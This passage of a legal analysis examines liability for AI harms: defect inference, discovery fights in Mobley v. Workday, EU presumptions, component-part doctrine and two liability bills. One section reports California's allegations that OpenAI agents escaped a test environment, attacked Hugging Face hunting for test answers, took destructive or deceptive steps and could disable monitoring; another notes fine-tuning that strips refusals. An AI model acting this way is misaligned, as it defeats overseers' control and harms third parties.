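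Attribution works better for groups of examples than for single ones. Reddy and colleagues studied models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, comparing 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 secure ones. Given one of each at random, their method scored the insecure example as closer to the model's harmful answers 86.5% of the time for one model and 60.4% for another, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The second result is weak, but the first would be useful evidence about a whole dataset, especially alongside a retraining test. However, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates poorly predicted what happened when researchers changed the data, so an expert who is able to retrain even a small model should do so.

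### When a malfunction is enough

Sometimes a plaintiff does not have to identify the specific defect. Under section 3 of the 1998 Restatement, a jury may infer that a product was defective if the accident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. For example, if the steering wheel comes off a new car, the driver does not have to show which bolt was faulty. In *Speller v. Sears* (2003), New York's highest court let a jury decide whether a refrigerator had started a fatal fire, because the family had offered expert evidence against the maker's explanation that the fire began with grease on the stove.

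The rule can apply to software. In 2013 a federal judge in California let a claim go to trial over a Toyota Camry that had allegedly accelerated by itself, although the plaintiff's experts could not identify the programming error responsible.

Whether an AI product's failure is evidence of a defect depends largely on what a well-made product ordinarily does. A good mole app still misses some cancers, so one missed cancer is not evidence of a defect. Much the same is true when a chatbot invents a fact, since every chatbot does this occasionally. But if a coding assistant answers a question about boredom by recommending a crime, a defect is the most likely explanation, unless the user or another company provoked the answer. The more often researchers show that careful training avoids such answers, the stronger the inference of a defect becomes. Developers who describe their safety measures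 in terms of outcomes would be the most exposed to liability, for the reason Geistfeld gives.

This rule makes it less important whether choosing data is a design decision. A jury that infers a defect from the malfunction does not have to decide whether the data, the code or the length of training caused it. However, some courts confine the rule to manufacturing defects or apply it sparingly, as the Texas court did in *Ledesma*.

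### Who has the evidence

American plaintiffs normally rely on discovery to get a developer's data, stored conversations and test results. But in *Mobley*, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on 29 May 2026 to make Workday hand over its tests for bias.

*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) reports that the judge held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests. Workday had stated that its lawyers curated the data for the tests, that the tests' overall purpose was legal advice and not business, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had waived the privilege by telling customers in a fact sheet that it tests for bias. The judge disagreed, because a company does not waive privilege merely by mentioning outside the lawsuit that the tests exist.

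She also refused to order Workday to produce job applicants' records, which belong to its customers, the employers, under their contracts. A clause allowed Workday to release the records if a court ordered it to, but did not give Workday a right to obtain them on demand. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the records from Workday. The judge encouraged everyone to cooperate, so the plaintiffs have to negotiate for the pass rates they need to prove a disparity.

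They did win access to Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce. Workday uses its own hiring tools, so those reports may show what it knew about disparities. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) adds that the judge thought even imperfect statistics had some value as evidence.

The order did not concern the data Workday used to train its tools. Privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so the plaintiffs can still ask an engineer under oath what data the model was trained on, and their own expert can test the software if they get access to it. But the order gives companies a reason to run every bias test through their lawyers. A company that does so and finds a serious disparity can keep the result to itself while telling customers that it tests. However, it generally cannot use a favorable test in its defense while withholding the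 rest. Under California's employment rule, which counts testing as relevant evidence, an employer that wants to rely on its tests will probably have to disclose them.

The judge's reasoning would not protect records that a company keeps for a regulator. The technical documentation that the EU's AI Act will require will therefore probably be easier for American plaintiffs to obtain than tests run by the company's own lawyers.

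### Disclosure and presumptions in Europe

The new product liability directive gives claimants part of American-style discovery, which most European countries have never had. Mondaq's *Radical changes to Europe's product liability rules adopted* explains that a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim "plausible". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, so the parties will argue about whether a claimant may see a whole dataset or only a description of it.

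Article 10 of the directive then helps claimants who still lack evidence. A court must presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can rebut each presumption.

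Another presumption, which seems to suit AI particularly well, applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof "excessively difficult", as quoted in National Law Review. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, was likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. So the family of the mole app's user might win without retraining the app, by showing that it was trained mainly on pale skin and missed cancers on dark skin unusually often. The claimant must still produce some evidence, and judges in different countries may disagree about how much is enough to make a defect likely.

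European judges had already begun to ease what claimants must prove. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes *Boston Scientific* (2015), in which the European Court of Justice held that heart devices from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the claimant's own device was faulty. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a vaccine case, the court allowed judges to infer defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even though scientists had not agreed that the vaccine could cause the disease. A claimant could cite that ruling if a manufacturer objected that nobody knows why emergent misalignment happens.

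The rejected job applicant still gains nothing from the directive. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal left and the case for trying again.

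### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is about behaviour that the company says it did not want. In July, about 700 AI agents running on experimental models attacked Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

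The California Attorney General says in the complaint both that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". These statements are compatible. OpenAI may not have known that its agents would target Hugging Face, but the state alleges that the company knew the agents could break into networks and often took destructive or deceptive steps to finish a task. If that is true, OpenAI could foresee this kind of harm without foreseeing the victim.

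The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment, which is strong evidence if the state can prove it. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates will matter, as they did in *Roe*, because only incidents before the attack can show what OpenAI should have expected in July. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI reported in October the discovery that agents inside the company could disable monitoring. Later incidents like this are better evidence that a court order is needed now.

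OpenAI told the Associated Press that the state's suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That complaint may be fair, but it weakens any argument that the danger was unforeseeable.

The choices about training that the state pleads concern safeguards and supervision, not data. In its opening account, the state alleges that OpenAI "deliberately omits or removes these protections while experimenting with and training its models", and Boone quotes an allegation that OpenAI "developed, trained and evaluated dangerous models". The opening account does not identify any dataset, label or rating that OpenAI should have chosen differently. The state's claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, which do not require it to prove a product defect. But public nuisance may require more than foreseeability. When a California appeals court in 2017 upheld liability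 for promoting lead paint, it relied on evidence that the manufacturers actually knew of the danger.

The state's approach also makes causation easier to prove. The state can argue that a secure test environment would have stopped the attack, whatever the models had learned, so it doesn't need retraining experiments or data attribution. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state wants OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from them and pay $2,500 per violation. By contrast, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in the same court in June, pleads design defect under strict liability and negligence.

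To blame the July attack on training data, a plaintiff would have to be more specific than the state. If OpenAI had rewarded its models for high scores without checking how they got them, the plaintiff could argue that this taught the agents to go looking for the answers. The best evidence would be a second model that OpenAI had rewarded more for honest attempts than for successful cheating. If that model had stayed inside the same flawed test environment, the plaintiff could show that the choice of training signal made the difference.

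## Dividing responsibility among data suppliers, developers and deployers

OpenAI trained the agents that attacked Hugging Face and also ran the test they escaped from, so California had only one company to sue. But several organizations often contribute to a model, and each has some reason to say another was responsible for the data.

### One chain and two harms

In a hypothetical case, a university group collects web pages into a dataset and publishes it for free for training language models. A laboratory trains a general-purpose model on the dataset and licenses the model to other companies. A software firm fine-tunes the model on hotel manuals and on a hotel company's past hiring decisions. The hotel company uses the fine-tuned model to answer staff questions and score résumés.

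A cleaner asks the assistant how to get mold off a bathroom wall. The assistant recommends mixing bleach with vinegar, as some of the web pages in its training data did. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which puts a guest in the hospital. The same month, the hiring software rejects a well-qualified woman because the hotel company's managers used to hire mostly men.

Any of the four organizations might have prevented the guest's injury. The university group gathered the pages, though it did not know that anyone would use them to advise cleaners. The laboratory chose the dataset and could have tested its model on household chemicals, which would have protected all its customers. The software firm had the best reason to run that test because it knew that cleaners would use the assistant. Questions about twenty common cleaning products would probably have exposed the problem. The hotel company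 could have told its staff to follow the labels on the bottles.

The web pages have little bearing on the rejected applicant's claim. The hotel company's managers made the biased decisions, and the software firm chose to use those decisions as training data. A plaintiff therefore needs to know which data caused the harm before she can tell who is to blame, and she will usually have to sue several companies to find out.

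### When the maker of a part is liable

Courts already have a rule, the component-part doctrine, for products that several companies build. Under section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, a commercial supplier of components is liable for harm caused by a defect in the component itself. It is also liable if it "substantially participates" in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

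In *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (Justice Drowota, 2001), a metal press crushed a worker's hand at a microwave oven factory in Memphis, and he lost three fingers and half his thumb. Komatsu had made the press. An infrared beam across the front was meant to stop the line if anything interrupted it, but another company had drawn a factory layout that put a robot in the beam's path, so the factory had to switch the beam off. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The appeals court then asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether state law included the component-part doctrine, and it held that it did. Without the doctrine, suppliers would need experts to check machines they had no part in designing.

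Under the Restatement's comments, substantial participation includes designing a part specially for the product or helping to alter the product so that the part fits. Technical advice about the part is not enough by itself. The laboratory has probably not participated enough to be liable if it only publishes instructions for fine-tuning its model, but it probably has if it sends engineers to help the software firm choose examples.

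If the laboratory did not help integrate its model, the guest has to show that the model was defective before the software firm fine-tuned it. Her expert can put the cleaner's question to the original model. If that model also recommends mixing bleach and vinegar, the laboratory supplied a defective part. If it warns against the mixture and only the fine-tuned version recommends it, the defect arose during integration.

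The software firm cannot escape liability by showing it licensed the model from a respected laboratory. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), New York's highest court held a carmaker liable for a defective wheel it had bought from a reputable manufacturer. The court explained that Buick should have put the parts through "ordinary and simple tests" (Open Casebook, *Products Liability*). For an assistant built for hotel cleaners, such tests would surely include asking it about bleach.

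### The claim against Google

Megan Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, whose founders had built the LaMDA chatbot while working at Google. Google replied that it had neither supplied any proprietary component of the Character.AI app nor substantially helped to integrate one.

The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida agreed that Google had not supplied a component if Character Technologies had only used technology like LaMDA's that Google had made public. The judge relied on a 2010 case in which the same court had held that brand-name drug companies did not supply a component just because a generic manufacturer copied their label.

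But Garcia also alleged that the model behind the app was "invented and initially built at Google", that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that it provided computing services and specialized chips without which Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". Taking these allegations as true, the judge let the claim proceed on the basis that Google was a component manufacturer. The alleged defect came from integrating a model that behaved like a human into the app. The judge also allowed a claim that Google had knowingly assisted Character Technologies, partly because Google's staff had studied the dangers of its models. The case settled before Garcia had to prove any of this.

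The allegation about the model is stronger than the one about computing. Renting out chips, even chips suited to a customer's needs, does not amount to helping design a chatbot's personality. The Restatement's comments also exclude suppliers that provide only technical services.

Eric Goldman worries on his blog that the ruling could make any company that lets others build on its model strictly liable for whatever they make. The doctrine is narrower, because it requires a defective component or substantial participation. But nearly every chat model sounds human. If a jury treated that as a defect in the model itself, its developer could be liable for an app built on it without having helped to build the app, which is much of what Goldman fears.

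The judge's distinction between supplying technology and inspiring it matters for data too. If a laboratory publishes its method for filtering web pages and a competitor copies it, mistakes included, the laboratory has not supplied a component. The university group in the invented chain can't argue that it supplied no component, because the laboratory in that chain trained on files the group had published.

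### Component, raw material or information

No court seems to have ruled on how to classify a training dataset. The choice between "component" and "raw material" has limited effect because the Restatement's comments count raw materials as product components, as *The Buck Stops Here* in the Florida Bar Journal explains. But a raw material is hard to call defective. Madden (1997), in *Liability of Suppliers of Natural Raw Materials*, argues that its seller should be liable only if the material itself has an unreasonably dangerous defect. Web data contains bad advice, much as gravel contains stones of the wrong size, and people who acquire either in bulk know they may have to sort it.

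Contamination is the main exception. Fischer (2002) cites the previous Restatement's example of raw coffee beans containing arsenic. In *Maxton v. Western States Metals*, Justice Kitching adds exceptions for inherently dangerous materials and for suppliers that exercise substantial control over the manufacturing. The photographs with blue dots that a saboteur planted in the mole app's data would be contamination. The pages about bleach and vinegar probably would not be, since any large collection of ordinary web pages will include some foolish advice. The answer might change if the university group had announced that it had removed dangerous household advice but had left it in.

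Courts also consider what other uses a material has. According to the Florida Bar Journal, they have traditionally held suppliers liable for components that have only one use or are dangerous in most of their uses. A collection of abusive forum posts is a bad choice for teaching a chatbot to talk but a good one for training a filter to recognize abuse, so it is hard to call the collection defective in itself. Photographs of moles labeled "cancerous" or "harmless" have far fewer uses, and if the labels are wrong, the photographs are dangerous in their main use.

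In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (Supreme Court of California, 2016), a foundry worker blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from metals and molding materials. The suppliers invoked the component-part doctrine. The court held that the doctrine protects suppliers when manufacturing has turned their material into a different product and a defect in that product injures someone, but not when the material itself causes the injury during its intended use.

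Training turns text into parameters, a change about as complete as any in manufacturing, so a supplier of training data should normally have this protection. The argument is weaker if the model reproduces a harmful page word for word, because the page is then more like asbestos that remains dangerous inside a finished product, which the court distinguished from the usual component case.

If a court treated the dataset as information, the university group would have an even better defense under *Winter*, the case about the mushroom guide. A plaintiff would cite *Brocklesby* in response, where a company was liable for a flight chart based on the government's faulty data. That comparison fits a company that sells labeled medical photographs for training diagnostic apps, because its customers rely on the labels much as pilots rely on a chart. It fits the university group poorly because the group's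 dataset is more like a library.

The group has another defense, because section 5 covers only those "engaged in the business" of supplying components. A university group that gives away one dataset is probably not in that business, while a company that sells labeled photographs is. The EU's new product liability directive treats raw materials as components but does not treat information as a product. It also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, though a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still responsible for that product.

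So the guest will probably recover nothing from the group that published the bad advice as training data. That seems right if the group did not know of any particular danger. If it faced lawsuits over every model trained on its pages, it would probably withdraw them, and outsiders would lose one of the few datasets they can inspect.

A critic could object that this rewards suppliers for not looking at how others use their data. But according to the Florida Bar Journal, a supplier that knows much more about a risk than the manufacturer can still be liable. The group would be in a much worse position if it had tested models trained on its dataset, found that they recommended poisonous mixtures and kept quiet.

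### When a software vendor counts as an employer

Title VII applies to employers and employment agencies, and does not mention the makers of components. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday argued that the statute did not cover it because it was only a software vendor. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument because Title VII's definition of "employer" includes "any agent" of an employer. A vendor can be an agent if an employer delegates to it something employers traditionally do, such as rejecting applicants.

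Judge Lin excluded the makers of ordinary software from liability as agents. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and remove everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because its program takes no part in the decision. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools did take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

She also gave the example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer that did not know about this could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so without this rule nobody would be liable.

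The judge rejected Mobley's separate theory that Workday was an employment agency, which the EEOC had supported, according to Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules that Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII*. Employment agencies "procure" employees, which she interpreted as finding candidates for employers, but Mobley had found the jobs himself. Another plaintiff might do better by challenging Fetch, a Workday tool that, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), brings past applicants to recruiters' attention, which is closer to finding candidates.

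Whether employers delegated these decisions is still disputed. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday told the court in November 2026 that it made none of the challenged decisions and that each customer switches on and configures the tools itself. It argues that the court could therefore decide only job by job whether Workday was an agent. The hearing is due on 9 March 2027.

The argument is good where recruiters read every application and decided for themselves, but much weaker where they looked only at the fifty highest scores, because they left the software to reject everyone else.

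In the hypothetical chain, the software firm is probably the hotel company's agent if its software rejects applicants without a person reviewing them. The firm could then be sued as well, but the hotel company would not be excused. In *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, Sellers (2026) reports lawyers' advice that employers remain liable for their vendors' mistakes.

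The laboratory looks more like the maker of the spreadsheet. Its position would be harder to defend if the software firm simply sent each résumé to the laboratory's model and followed its advice on whom to interview, because Judge Lin's test depends on the function the software performs. Even then, the hotel company delegated its decisions to the software firm and may never have heard of the laboratory. An applicant will find it harder to hold the laboratory liable under Title VII than the guest will under product liability, where supplying a defective component is enough.

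### Two bills on deployers

The two bills that define AI design also contain rules for deployers. The table compares the introduced versions of the AI LEAD Act (S.2937) in the U.S. Congress and SB3502 in the Illinois General Assembly.

| | AI LEAD Act | SB3502 |
|---|---|---|
| When a deployer is liable as a developer | It makes a "substantial modification", or its intentional misuse contrary to the intended use causes the harm | It makes a "material and substantial change", or its intentional misuse contrary to the express warranty causes the harm |
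| Small deployers | No exemption | Exempt if they have fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users |
| Open-source models | No exemption | People who use one without substantially modifying it are not developers |
| Absent or insolvent developer | The deployer can be liable in its place | No such rule |

Under the federal bill, a change is a substantial modification only if it alters the product's purpose, function, design or intended use and the developer neither authorized it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. The laboratory licensed its model for fine-tuning, so the software firm could argue that it made no substantial modification, however much its data changed the model.

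The guest can reply that the software firm is itself a developer of the hotel assistant, regardless of what the laboratory authorized. The bill defines a developer to include anyone who "designs" an AI system, and it counts choosing training data and fine-tuning as design. This is the better interpretation, because otherwise the laboratory's license could excuse its customers from responsibility for data that the laboratory never sees.

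The bill protects a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but the word "anticipated" could weaken that protection for laboratories that publish their models. If someone downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on a few thousand examples so that it stops refusing dangerous requests, the laboratory could hardly claim that the change was unanticipated, even if it had forbidden it. The laboratory's defense will weaken as this practice becomes more common.

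The Illinois bill does not define a "material and substantial change". A court might judge a change by the size of the new dataset or by its effect on the model. Effect is the better measure, since Betley and colleagues needed only 6,000 examples to make GPT-4o misbehave on unrelated subjects. But the bill also provides that a use the developer intended is not such a change, so permission to fine-tune may protect the software firm there too. The exemption for small deployers is strangely broad because a deployer has to meet only one of the two limits. A startup with ten employees and five million users would qualify.

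Neither bill would have much effect on the university group. A dataset makes no predictions, so it is not an AI system under the federal definition, and publishing one does not make the group a developer. Under both bills, the relevant choice is the laboratory's selection of the dataset for its model. Giving the model away would not exempt the laboratory, because the Illinois exception protects users of an open model, not its creators.

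The bills differ most when a developer can't pay. Suppose the guest's losses come to $1 million, the laboratory is bankrupt, and a jury finds the laboratory 70% responsible and the software firm 30%. The software firm is liable as a deployer that substantially changed the model. Under SB3502 the court would reduce the software firm's damages by the laboratory's share, so the guest would recover $300,000. Under the federal bill the software firm could also have to pay the laboratory's $700,000, because a deployer can be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. If the developer is solvent and part of the lawsuit, the court must dismiss a deployer that has done nothing to make itself liable.

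Even the hotel company, which changed nothing, could be held liable in its suppliers' place if both went bankrupt. The rule would give it a reason to check its suppliers' finances and insurance, and to hesitate before using a free model from a foreign laboratory. The federal bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, but that won't help if the developer ignores the requirement or has no money.

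The rule does not apply in reverse. Even if the software firm went bankrupt, the federal bill would not make a wealthy laboratory pay for a defect that arose only in fine-tuning. Section 5 would not either, and the Florida Bar Journal defends that result, arguing that plaintiffs should not be able to pursue component suppliers just because the suppliers have money.

SB3502 would also encourage companies to pass on information about data. It would create a presumption that a product is not defective if the deployer had taken certain precautions, such as testing it and keeping a data sheet on the sources and volume of its training data. The hotel company could hardly produce such a sheet unless the software firm and the laboratory gave it the information.

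### Contracts and indemnities

Companies often decide among themselves who will pay for a lawsuit. The hotel company would be wise to get an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses, from the software firm. The software firm would want one from the laboratory, but the laboratory's license might instead limit its liability to the fees it received in the past year, say $40,000.

Suppose the guest wins $1 million from the software firm, and the laboratory's model was already defective when the firm licensed it. Because of the limit in the license, the software firm might recover only $40,000 from the laboratory. The guest never agreed to that limit, so she could have sued the laboratory directly for the full amount. The companies' contracts determine only how they share the cost, and an indemnity is worth nothing if the company that gave it is insolvent.

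By contrast, people who sign up for a product themselves, such as users of the companion chatbot, will have accepted its terms of service. Courts sometimes enforce such terms, though minors can usually cancel their contracts. The AI LEAD Act would prohibit developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers or in terms of service, which might make the $40,000 limit unenforceable.

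A manufacturer without an indemnity can sometimes still recover from a supplier, but it may have to prove that the supplier's part was defective. The Florida Bar Journal describes *Bostrom Seating v. Crane Carrier* (2004), in which a garbage truck driver sued the truck's manufacturer after a rollover, and the manufacturer tried to recover from the company that made the driver's seat. The Texas Supreme Court rejected the manufacturer's claim because there was no evidence that the seat was defective. The software firm would have the same difficulty if the model was dangerous only because of the firm's own fine-tuning.

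Passing on the cost of discrimination is harder. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court held that an employer liable under Title VII has no federal right to recover part of what it owes from a union that shared the blame. An employer that wants its software vendor to share the cost therefore needs a contract, and a court may refuse to enforce it. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), a federal appeals court refused to let an apartment owner pass all its liability under disability access laws to its architect, because an owner that could do so would have less reason to obey those laws. If a court applied that reasoning to Title VII, the hotel company might have to bear the cost of the biased résumé scores itself, even though the software firm chose the label.
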